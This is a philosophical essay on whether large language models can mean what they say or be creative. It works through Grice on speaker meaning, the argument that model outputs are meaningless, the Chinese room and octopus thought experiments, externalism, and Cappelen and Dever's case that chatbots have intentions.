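# Can AI Understand What People Mean, and Is Human Creativity Different in Kind?

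## The two distinctions and the argument built on them

Descartes wrote in 1637 that he could imagine a machine that utters words, but not one that arranges them into a meaningful answer to whatever people say to it, "as the dullest of men can do". Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, appear to challenge his claim. Some people reply that this appearance is misleading. Their argument depends on two distinctions, one between doing and meaning and the other between recombining and creating. In their view, AI systems learn what humans do but never what humans mean, and they can describe or recombine human creations but cannot create as a person does. They conclude that AI cannot be smarter than people.

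### Doing and meaning

The best-known illustration of the gap between doing and meaning comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz popularized it in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has an involuntary twitch, while the other is winking at a friend. The two movements would look the same on film, so nobody could tell from the film alone which boy had winked, or whether either had. Only the wink carries a message. The winker is deliberately conveying something definite to a particular person, using a code that his society already has, without the rest of the company noticing.

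For Ryle, winking is contracting your eyelid on purpose where a public code makes that a conspiratorial signal. The winker does not move his eyelid and then also wink, and the meaning is not an extra event behind the movement. The two boys differ in purpose and in their use of the code, neither of which the film shows.

Ryle then adds a third boy, who contracts his eyelid to parody the wink and amuse his friends. If he doubts his talent as a mimic, he may rehearse at home in front of a mirror. The original winker may have been faking, to make outsiders believe in a plot that did not exist. The eyelid moves in much the same way each time. Ryle called a report of the movement alone a "thin description", and a report that includes what the person was trying to do a "thick description".

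Geertz admitted that all this might seem artificial, and added a story from his field notes about events in the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and took his goods. A local trade pact entitled him to damages, so he went with a tribal sheikh into rebel country, where the robbers' tribe agreed to pay five hundred sheep. When he drove the sheep home, the French soldiers in the fort did not believe his explanation. They accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and kept the sheep. The French saw a sign of treason in the same flock that Cohen considered a lawful payment.

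### Speaker meaning and sentence meaning

The wink shows that there is a difference but doesn't define it. Much later work starts from the definition that the British philosopher Paul Grice gave in *Meaning* (1957). He first set aside a use of the word "mean" that has nothing to do with communication. When a doctor says that a patient's spots mean measles, the remark is true only if the patient has measles, and nobody meant anything by the spots. But three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted, because the conductor meant something by ringing. Grice called the spots a case of natural meaning and the bell a case of nonnatural meaning, which was the kind he wanted to explain.

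An everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) makes his answer easier to follow. You have stopped at a junction at night, and a driver coming the other way flashes her headlights at you. You work out that your own lights must be off. She has told you so, without a word, because she flashed her lights with three intentions:

- that you believe that your lights are off;
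- that you recognise that she intends you to believe it;
- that your recognising this be part of your reason for believing it.

Speaker meaning is what a person intends to get across by an utterance on a particular occasion. An utterance here can be a gesture or a flash of headlights as well as words. The speaker has a communicative intention, which is a layered intention to affect an audience partly by getting them to recognise that very intention.

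Grice had a reason for including the last item on the list, even though it looks fussy. Suppose that someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mrs X being far too familiar with another man. Mr X would have drawn the same conclusion if he had come across the photograph by accident, so the person showing it has let him know something but has not, in the relevant sense, meant anything by it. Now suppose that the person draws the scene instead. The drawing will persuade Mr X only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him, and not as a doodle. His recognition of the intention matters in this case, so there is speaker meaning.

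None of this requires speakers to rehearse their intentions before they speak. Grice said he did not want to be "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences". A conscious plan is good but not conclusive evidence of what someone intends, and people can mean things without one.

Philosophers have been finding problems with the details ever since. If Rachel asks Roger for the name of an approaching acquaintance and he answers "Rose", the sound of the name is enough to jog her memory, and recognizing his intention gives her no further reason to believe the answer. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer responded to cases like this by dropping the requirement that the hearer's recognition of the intention serve as a reason. He also worried about speakers who hide some of their intentions, so he required that everything relevant be out in the open, meaning that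 speaker and hearer both know it and know that they both know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these repairs change which intentions count and how visible they must be. They still explain speaker meaning by what the speaker intends.

Sentence meaning is what the words mean by the conventions of the language, whoever produces them. It often differs from speaker meaning. Suppose a motorist says that she is low on petrol, and a passer-by answers, "There is a station around the corner." The sentence locates a petrol station but leaves open whether it has shut for the night. The passer-by implies that it is probably open, since the remark would otherwise be useless to her. He could take back that suggestion without contradicting himself, by adding that he does not know the opening hours, but he could not take back the claim that there is a station in the same way. Neale,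 in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, credits Grice with also separating out what the speaker says on the occasion, which lies between sentence meaning and speaker meaning. For example, "He is late" has one meaning in English, but people use it to say different things about different men.

It is harder to say how sentence meaning depends on speakers. In 1957 Grice suggested, as a "first shot", that what an expression means in general comes down to what people intend to bring about with it. About a decade later he gave a more complicated account, in which speakers have a repertoire of procedures for using and combining words, and follow the rules of their language without being able to state them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common mistake to read him as reducing sentence meaning entirely to intentions. Even on the later account, though, a sentence gets its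 meaning from the practice of a community whose members use it to mean things.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a system that its developers train to predict text, and then usually train further on human preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. Millière and Buckner describe the machinery. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units in which every connection has a numerical weight. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next:

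P(token *i* | token 1, token 2, …, token *i* − 1)

For instance, a decent model gives "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over millions or billions of examples. To write something, the trained model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and takes the longer text as its next input.

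Developers call this stage pretraining. The model learns from text and code, often trillions of words, taken from websites, books, articles and other sources. People wrote most of it for one another, but the model receives it as strings of tokens, without the faces, voices or surroundings of a conversation. The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

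Posttraining turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on curated prompts with suitable responses to teach it the format of a conversation. People also rank alternative responses, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer, usually to make it more helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can train the model on tasks with checkable answers too, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. Here the training signal depends on whether the result is correct, so the model does not need a human solution to copy.

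### What counts as creative

The word "creative" can describe a person, a process or a product. The standard definition of creativity concerns products and requires them to be both new and valuable or fitting. Novelty alone is not enough. Scientific American's *The Philosophy of Creativity* points out that a meaningless string of letters can be new but worthless, and Xie (2025), *Human Creativity and AI*, gives the example of a chair that nobody can sit on. Some researchers write "useful", "appropriate" or "effective" instead of "valuable". Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, report that the definition is widely accepted and that the article named after it is the most cited in the *Creativity Research Journal*.

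Novelty and value, the two halves of the definition, each need a distinction. Something can be new to its maker or new in history, which the philosopher Margaret Boden calls psychological and historical creativity. Newton and Leibniz could both have been psychologically creative in inventing calculus, whoever did it first. For value, Xie reports Berys Gaut's suggestion that we distinguish being good from being good of its kind. A sophisticated instrument of torture may be good of its kind even though it ought not to exist, and its designer may have been creative.

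A definition of this sort leaves open how the product came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on creativity raises the question of whether creating must also express the creator's agency, and several writers think it must. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul argue that real creativity is an expression of agency, and that this explains why people hesitate to call an AI system creative even when its pictures are beautiful. The psychologist Mark Runco, who co-wrote the much-cited article on the standard definition, grants that an AI system's output can be original and effective but objects that it lacks the authenticity and intentionality of human work. In a later review, he again bases his refusal to call AI creative largely on the processes people use when they create. These writers share a core requirement, the intentional agency condition,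 under which something is creative only if it comes from an agent acting on goals that it represents and wants.

### The argument

The claims about meaning and creation can form one argument. Different writers defend different parts of it, and few would accept all of it.

1. AI learns from records of what people do.
2. What people do does not fix what they mean.
3. So AI does not grasp what people mean.
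4. Human creation springs from meaning and intention, while a machine only describes or recombines.
5. Being smarter than people requires such creation.
6. So AI cannot be smarter than people.

For a language model, the records in premise (1) are mostly text people have left behind, which counts here as something they did. A defender of the argument draws premise (2) from the wink. The premise is a claim of underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses. The film of the eyelid fits a twitch, a wink, a parody and a rehearsal equally well. The meaning at issue is speaker meaning. Premise (3) rests on the thought that a learner with only the film, or only the text, has no way to choose among the hypotheses, however much film or text it gets.

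Premise (4) moves from understanding to creation. A model that has processed a great many poems can describe what poems are like and combine their parts in ways nobody has tried. A poet, on this view, has something to say and writes the poem to say it. The defender therefore takes the difference to be one of kind, which more of the same ability would not remove, rather than one of degree, which a larger model or longer training might eliminate. Premise (5) extends the argument from creation to intelligence, a word that researchers define in several ways.

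Philosophers who write about these questions disagree about intention. Some hold that meaning something and creating something require intentions, and that machines have none. Others agree that intentions are necessary but hold that language models have them. A third group holds that an output can be meaningful or creative even if the system that produced it had no intentions.

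## The view that meaning and creating need intentions that machines lack

Anyone who holds this view must defend both that meaning and creating require an intention and that machines have none. The argument that meaning requires an intention rests mostly on cases where the words alone don't settle what someone has said, while the argument about creativity rests on accidents, natural processes and the way people give praise.

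### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions. Language models lack those intentions, they argue, so their outputs have no literal meaning. This is an unusually strong claim, since many people who doubt that a chatbot intends anything would still grant that its sentences have their usual English meanings.

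They start with a woman called Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." "Bat" could mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that what she has said depends on which one she meant to tell people about.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye test whether the surroundings could settle which meaning Sita expresses. They change the story so that the thing in the window is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone except Sita can see. Her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the equipment, but she believes that an animal is stuck there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, she was talking about an animal, and her intention outweighed both the facts and her listeners' sensible interpretation. In another version, Sita is sure that the thing is one kind of bat or the other but cannot tell which. It would then be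 very odd for her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", which suggests that a speaker normally needs one of the two meanings in mind.

Pronouns raise the same difficulty, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will picture Maya in Maya's glasses. But if they already know that Sita has poor eyesight and needs her red glasses to see far, they will picture Sita in them. Maya could also be wearing Sita's glasses, or Sita could be wearing Maya's. Because the text mentions both women, the ambiguity remains even if a language model, which cannot point at anybody, can use pronouns only for people the text has mentioned. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model produced these sentences with no intention about who wore what, there would be no fact about what it had said.

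Their third example is "Malik is quite tall," said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. The average for his age is 102 to 109 cm, a figure Hattiangadi and Schoubye say they got from ChatGPT. The sentence is true if it compares Malik with other five-year-olds and false if it compares him with people in general, and Sita's intention determines which comparison applies. They make an exception for a model that is "piggy-backing" on what the user has just written. This exception may cover much ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot whether a child is tall usually give the child's age.

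### From "bat" to every word

So far the argument covers only expressions whose conventional meaning leaves something open, and even there, one could say the sentence about the glasses has several meanings rather than none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a further argument to extend it to all words.

The argument begins from the fact that a string of letters has no meaning of its own. The same string could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. Its meaning in English comes from arbitrary conventions, which change over time, as they have for "awful" and "bully", and vary from place to place. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in Britain, but in Canada it is about footwear. A speaker therefore has to adopt one set of conventions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's attitudes can determine which one. But the speaker is not free to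 choose any meaning. Sita cannot mean the back of a car by "boot" when speaking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her. To use a word with its ordinary meaning, she needs some belief about what it means, an intention to express something, and some belief about how other people will take it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, like Grice, do not require conscious planning and allow the attitudes to be implicit, so this requirement is less demanding of a small child than it seems. Sita has a concept for each meaning she knows, including two for "bat". If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she intends to talk about the animal.

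Logical words seem the best candidates for an exception, because "and" does not refer to anything in the world. On one theory, a speaker means *and* by a word if she uses it according to two rules: she infers "A and B" from A together with B, and she infers either one from "A and B". A model might well follow both rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that many things unrelated to language fit the same pattern. An AND gate in a circuit, for example, outputs a 1 only when both inputs are 1, and a 1 may stand for high voltage or for a light being on. They hold that the pattern amounts to the English "and" only if it joins statements, and they have already argued that a model makes no statements.

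Extending the claim to every word is less secure than the examples that come before it. In the bat story, Sita's intention chooses between two meanings that "bat" already has in English. The claim that words produced without intentions have no meaning at all goes further. Suppose someone draws word cards from a hat and happens to lay out "Snow is white". Nobody has said that snow is white, but many people would hold that the sentence still means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that the reader is supplying the meaning. They and those people disagree about whether conventions give meaning to the sentence itself or only to somebody's use of it.

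### Why a model would lack the intentions

The case against machines begins with how text is converted into tokens. A program forms the tokens from strings of characters that often occur together, whether or not those strings mean anything. Each token then gets a number and a vector, which is a list of numbers the network can process. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" gets the same vector for the animal as for the sports equipment, so nothing in the vector could determine which one the model is writing about. They add that developers train networks of the same design on images, brain scans and proteins, so nothing available to the network shows that its numbers stand for text rather than the brain activity of a fish.

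They also argue that since developers train a model to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs it has would be about which tokens tend to go together, and any intention it has would be to predict the next one. Sita, by contrast, might tell someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University by remembering where the F train goes. She can word the directions in several ways without changing them. A model picks each token partly at random from a list of likely ones. The alternatives may have quite different meanings, and the model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different days.

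The point about "bat" is right only for the first step of processing. In later steps the network recalculates each token's vector using the tokens before it, so "bat" ends up with one vector after "vampire" and another after "cricket". That does not show that the model intends anything. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye count a concept that leads someone to speak as an intention, and a state that varies with the sense of the word and affects what comes next is at least a candidate for that role. The argument from tokens is too broad, because it would also apply to infants, who hear speech as a stream of sound without clear gaps between the words and still learn to find the words.

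The argument from training has a similar weakness. The outcome a process selects for does not determine what the resulting system represents. Evolution favoured people who had surviving children, yet people can intend to give directions to a university. Some models are also trained on tasks with checkable answers, so prediction is only part of their training. We need evidence about how models work to tell whether they have internal states that deserve to be called intentions, and some philosophers think the evidence favours the view that they do.

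### Meaning by pretence

People can learn from a chatbot's outputs even if those outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." The ant has said nothing, but Sita reads the trail as English and thinks of either the animal or the kind of bat used in sports. She is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning a reader supplies through this kind of pretence "ersatz meaning".

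People read chatbots in the same way. Someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly. On this account, there is no fact about what "bat" means in that answer. The reader takes it to mean the animal because only then is the reply relevant and true. Pretending that the word has this meaning is useful, because choosing the interpretation that teaches us most is a good policy.

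This explains why the outputs seem meaningful better than it explains why they are so often right. People can learn about mammals by reading a chatbot's outputs, but not by reading ant trails as English. Charitable interpretation cannot be the whole reason, since the words must also be true under that interpretation. Part of the reason must be that the model learned from text by people who were mostly trying to say true things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that they leave open how people gain knowledge from a chatbot if its outputs are not testimony. A critic can take the model's dependence on the people who wrote its training text as a sign that its outputs have some meaning of their own, inherited from those people.

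### The Chinese room and the octopus

Two older thought experiments reach similar conclusions. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to identify the characters by shape and pass other characters back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of the characters mean. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

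Critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including its rules and records, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know what the characters meant. Another reply was that the program could understand if it ran in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle thought the camera would only give the man more symbols to process, and he still wouldn't know what they were about.

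In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know what the words "bear" and "stick" refer to.

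Bender and Koller treated meaning as a relation between words and what people intend to communicate with them. They concluded that a system trained only on the form of language, the marks and sounds themselves, has no way to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, an octopus learns to imitate two islanders by intercepting their messages, but it can't help when one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to fend it off with sticks. This now looks like a poor test, because chatbots readily give sensible advice about bears and sticks, having learned from far more text than two islanders could exchange. A defender can say that this shows only the effect of more text. That defence is consistent, but it gives up the idea that a system without meaning would reveal the lack by failing to help.

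The three arguments have different targets. Searle's applies to any program, however it came about and however well it performs, and adding a camera would make no difference. Bender and Koller's octopus lacks contact with the things people talk about, and they accept that training on more than text could in principle supply some of that contact. Hattiangadi and Schoubye share the worry about contact but say their own argument does not depend on it. They think a model with perfect sources of information about bats would still need an intention to settle which kind it was writing about.

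### Borrowing a meaning from other people

People often talk about things they have had no contact with. In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen used this fact to argue that a language model can refer to things in the same way. In their example, Luke first hears of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano in an article that consists of one false sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the result. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but he can still refer to him because he got the name from people who used it for Peano.

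This is an application of semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people have used the words in a model's training text to refer to particular things, and a model that picks up the words from those people may pick up the reference too. On this proposal, a model can refer to bears without having encountered one, just as Luke can refer to Peano.

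Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but say that deferring to other people itself requires an intention. They quote Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides to use the name for his pet aardvark, his later uses refer to the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen expected this reply and suggest that the intention would have to be very slight, something like a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They see no clear argument either way on whether models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention could not settle which kind of bat someone is talking about, because English speakers have used "bat" for both kinds and the word's history therefore includes both.

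Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, gives a different argument against the proposal. He argues that a word's history cannot be all that fixes its reference, even for people. Wherever anyone has used "water" in the presence of H2O, oxygen has been present too, so that history cannot explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Ostertag considers whether people might defer to chemists, who would reserve the word for pure samples, but chemists use it differently for a warm bath and for an isotope-sensitive experiment.

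Ostertag's argument makes it hard to do without intentions altogether, but it leaves open *whose* intentions are needed. Perhaps human speakers' intentions helped fix what "water" refers to, and later users inherit that reference. The aardvark case does not rule this out. Someone decides to use a name for something new, and his decision breaks the link with Napoleon. A rule that users inherit a word's reference unless they decide otherwise would explain this equally well, and under that rule a model with no intentions would inherit every word's reference. The rule is less helpful for "bat", which has two references to inherit, although the surrounding words will often leave only one that fits. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is therefore strongest for outputs that stay ambiguous in context, and much less convincing for a plain sentence about Peano.

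### Spilled paint and pearls

The parallel claim about creativity is the intentional agency condition. The philosopher Berys Gaut supplied many of the examples that support it. In *Can AI create with flair*, Helliwell recounts one in which an artist knocks over a pot of paint, which lands on a canvas and makes a beautiful and original picture. Gaut denies that this was creative, even though the picture is new and valuable.

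Gaut's other cases come from nature. An oyster can make a beautiful new pearl, a tree can grow a distinctive canopy, and movements of the earth's crust can produce diamonds. If creativity were only a disposition to make new things that are good of their kind, all three would count as creative, and he thinks they obviously do not. He says they lack "flair". According to Paul and Stokes's summary in *Attributing Creativity*, a person with flair acts with a purpose, understands what she is working with, uses her judgement, and evaluates the work as she goes, so that she knows when to change course or stop.

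Gaut holds that someone who creates something cannot know in advance precisely both the end and the means of reaching it. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, calls this the ignorance principle and illustrates it with two carpenters. One picks an ornate dollhouse from a guidebook and follows every step. The other starts with a vague idea, tries things out and changes them to suit her taste. Both dollhouses are beautiful, but only the second carpenter is creative. Picasso reportedly described his own work in a similar way: "To know what you're going to draw, you have to begin drawing."

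The principle is compatible with the demand for intention if the intention can be general. Nobody can intend a result in detail without knowing what it will be, but the second carpenter can intend to build a dollhouse she will like, and she recognises what she likes when she sees it. The details that make her work original are then not part of her plan. She discovers them in a search guided by her general intention, which also guides her choice of what to keep.

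Two explanations fit the spilled paint example equally well. The picture may be uncreative because the artist did not intend it, or because she got it by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes a snowboarder whose tracks, without his knowing it, form a pleasing pattern when seen from above. He was at least doing something on purpose, but the pattern's beauty was again both unintended and lucky, so this example also fits both explanations.

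Luck is involved even in the oyster's case. Oysters make pearls by a regular process, so they look like better evidence than the paint that creating needs intention, but an oyster is coating an irritant and would do the same whether or not the result was beautiful. A process that produced new and valuable things *because* they were valuable, by trying alternatives and keeping the good ones, would not depend on such luck, and we cannot tell from either example whether it would also need an intention. Brainard points out that her houseplants grow toward the window neither by accident nor intentionally. Ruling out accident therefore does not establish intention, including in a machine whose good results are no accident.

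### Praise and responsibility

In a separate argument, Paul and Stokes say that to call something creative is to praise it, and that people do not deserve praise for things they are not responsible for. They think anyone who said "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it" would have misunderstood the word "creative". So would anyone who called Einstein's special theory of relativity creative but denied that he deserves any credit for it. A sunset can be breathtaking, but calling it creative sounds like nonsense.

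Paul and Stokes also look at how people defend a judgement of creativity. Someone who calls a Jackson Pollock painting creative, and has to say why, will probably describe how he put the canvas on the floor, dripped and threw the paint, and wanted the picture to express the movements of painting it. They conclude that people who seem to be judging only a product are also assuming something about how somebody produced it.

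Paul and Stokes's hardest example for defenders of machine creativity is an imaginary world whose inhabitants make things as useful and beautiful as ours purely by instinct, as easily as we breathe and without intending to. Paul and Stokes hold that this world would not have "a shred of creativity", even though the good results are not luck. If they are right, reliable success is not enough for creativity, which also requires an intention.

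They admit that none of their arguments is conclusive alone, and the imaginary world illustrates why. The verdict on it is an intuition about the point in dispute, so someone who already thinks that unintended work can be creative has no reason to share it. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) quotes Currie and Turner's observation that intuitions typically drive the connection between creativity and agency, and adds that generative AI increasingly challenges those intuitions. People also start from different intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rudolf Arnheim and, more recently, Margaret Boden are willing to attribute creativity to trees or evolutionary processes, and some have proposed dropping the condition entirely.

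Praise may also depend on something other than the will. *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* describes a painter who sees, perhaps after many attempts, that certain strokes will make a smile enigmatic and serve the purpose of the picture. She deserves credit for seeing this, even though she did not decide to see it. On this account, creative merit rests on a spontaneous response that is not under voluntary control. This weakens the inference from praise to intention, but it does little to support praising a machine, because the painter's response still expresses an active self.

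### Brainard on curiosity

Brainard asks what a machine would need to be responsible for its work. She had ChatGPT write a sonnet about cheese, and found it funny and recognisably a sonnet. The philosopher Gary Watson holds that an action belongs to an agent, in the sense relevant to responsibility, only if it reveals what the agent stands for. The sonnet expresses a deep love of cheese, but Brainard says ChatGPT does not love cheese, so the poem does not reveal what ChatGPT stands for.

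She also considers a stronger kind of responsibility, which the philosopher Susan Wolf explains with the painter El Greco. If an eye condition had made him unable to notice the elongated style of his portraits, he would still have painted them intentionally, but Wolf thinks we should judge him differently because he could not see in them what we see. This kind of responsibility requires a creator to be able to appreciate what she has made, as well as to intend it. ChatGPT cannot appreciate the taste of cheese, for example, because it has never tasted any.

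Brainard then adds her own condition, that the creator must be curious. She argues that being creative always involves gaining something like knowledge or understanding, which is why following a guidebook does not count. She thinks it would be surprising if the creator's agency had nothing to do with this gain, so the creator must be partly motivated by it, and that motivation is curiosity. The second carpenter, for example, wants to find out what she can build. A model may learn things, but in Brainard's view it does not matter to the model whether it does.

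Brainard's condition is hard to apply to people who created under pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one historian's claim that the Poles beat the French in breaking the German Enigma code because they were more afraid of invasion. The codebreakers certainly wanted to know how the code worked, but perhaps only to avoid being conquered. The condition is fairly easy to meet if wanting knowledge for some other purpose counts as curiosity, but some impressive human work may not qualify if its creators had to want knowledge for its own sake. Brainard requires only that curiosity be part of the motive, so fear and money can be motives too, but she does not say how large a part curiosity must play.

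She restricts her claim to the large language models publicly available in summer 2023. She does not think a system must lack curiosity because it is artificial, and she accepts that nothing in physics obviously prevents a machine from doing what a brain does. Her argument therefore does not establish a difference in kind between people and machines in general.

Some of Brainard's argument no longer applies. Brainard relied on a report that GPT-4 had no equivalent of a scratchpad for working through a problem and did not review its answers unless a user asked. Many later models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also build agents, which are models that run repeatedly with tools such as a search engine or a program for running code. An agent can try an approach, test the result and discard it without human help. This is closer, at least in behavior, to the critical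 reflection that Brainard found missing.

Brainard's remark that a model will pursue nothing "unless it has been told to" also needs qualifying. A person usually gives an agent its overall task, but the agent then chooses smaller goals and looks for information that nobody told it to find. Under the behavioural test that Brainard takes from the philosopher Lani Watson, someone who turns down free information about a subject is usually not curious about it. An agent that looks for information passes this test, but so would a student who cares only about the exam, and nobody calls a search engine's indexing program curious for gathering information all day. Brainard's 2023 claim that nothing matters to the model still applies. Part of her evidence was ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences, but this is weak evidence because training shapes what a model writes about itself. Better performance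 on long tasks does not refute the claim, since an agent could search just as hard whether or not it cared what it found.

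## The view that language models have intentions of their own

Someone who accepts that meaning and creating require intentions can still hold that language models do both, on the grounds that the models have intentions. One can argue for this from ordinary conversations with a chatbot, or by looking inside the network for states that function as intentions.

### From one answer to a whole mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the boldest version of this view. They hold that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that has beliefs and desires, makes plans and acts on them. They leave aside whether it is conscious.

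They begin with what any user can observe. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. It will suggest things to do there for a weekend. If it credits a book to the wrong philosopher and you correct it, it admits the mistake and thanks you. Cappelen and Dever then add a series of links between capacities:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
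- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Answering a question is a speech act, and therefore an action.
- Anything that acts has intentions that shape its actions.
- Anything that has intentions has goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

If the observations and the links are correct, a chatbot that tells you the capital of France has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that it does.

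Cappelen and Dever offer the links as good evidence, not as definitions. An action is a strong sign of an intention, even if there could in principle be actions without one. They answer the Chinese room and octopus thought experiments in the same way. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could conceivably be standing there. In their view, the thought experiments show only that fluent answers *could* come from something without a mind. A sceptic must also name a feature that minds need and show that language models lack it.

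Someone could also accept the observations but reject the inferences drawn from them. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and agrees that it has answered him, but denies that it knows the answer. They reply that we constantly infer knowledge from answers. We do this when we set exams, and when we go back to a friend who could tell us who directed *Pierrot le Fou*. If Adam makes this inference for people but not for Claude, he needs to give a reason for the difference.

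### "Just a next-word predictor"

The usual reason for denying that chatbots understand words is that they are "just" next-word predictors, or autocomplete on a huge scale. Cappelen and Dever call this a fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil and also a great painting. Likewise, a model may predict words and also understand them.

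A more careful sceptic adds that prediction accounts for everything the model does. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) similarly argues that learned probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise how a model operates. He also argues that the model's apparent intentionality, meaning that its states are about things, is only derived. In the same way, a road sign is about the next town only because people put it up and read it. Keshet's main concern is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent that can make commitments and regard its actions as its own.

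Cappelen and Dever reply to the sceptic's claim that prediction explains everything a model does. If "everything the model does" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has explained how a model understands and has not shown that it doesn't. If it leaves them out, the sceptic has assumed what he set out to prove. But a sceptic can avoid both problems by describing the behaviour neutrally, as certain words appearing after certain other words, and arguing that we can explain all of it without mentioning beliefs. Similarly, mechanics dismiss gremlins because they can explain an engine's faults without them.

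But the sceptic then has to give that explanation, and "it predicts the next word" only names the training task. A system that has to predict the words of a physics textbook might do better if it represents some physics. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on models' inner workings makes it increasingly hard to defend the view that they merely imitate. They add that the findings support this conclusion only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

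### What an observer can see

The weakest part of Cappelen and Dever's argument is its opening observation that ChatGPT answers questions. A sceptic will say that she only saw text appear and read it as an answer. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* leaves open whether a model that produces the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything. If only something with a mind can answer a question, the opening observation assumes the conclusion.

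Cappelen and Dever see the danger. They compare it to a murder trial, where the prosecution cannot offer its conclusion, "Jones murdered Smith with malice aforethought", as evidence. They reply that no starting point will persuade everybody, and that theirs is at least a reaction almost everyone has before adopting a theory. They also think demanding a theory first is a mistake. Biologists found frogs long before they could say what makes something a frog. We can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, without first defining understanding.

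Cappelen and Dever's second argument is that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them. They put our accuracy at well over 99%. We think our neighbours are talking to us, for example, but never that the pavement is. Even ELIZA, an early chatbot that ran on a few simple rules, did not fool people for long. A company vice-president who mistook it for a colleague called the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences. On this argument, because vast numbers of people who use today's chatbots judge that the chatbots understand and answer them, we have a great deal of evidence that they do.

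That record is less impressive than it looks, because until recently only people could hold a long conversation. Someone who treated fluent conversation as the sign of a mind would have been right nearly every time, and we could not have told from the record whether she was detecting minds or only fluency. Chatbots are the first case where something might be fluent without having a mind. Cappelen and Dever consider something close to this worry in a footnote, and reply that we readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But a story's author decides whether the creature has a mind, so the reader has nothing to detect. The example of Nora has a similar gap, because the Mandarin speakers who test her assume she has a mind and are only finding out which language she speaks.

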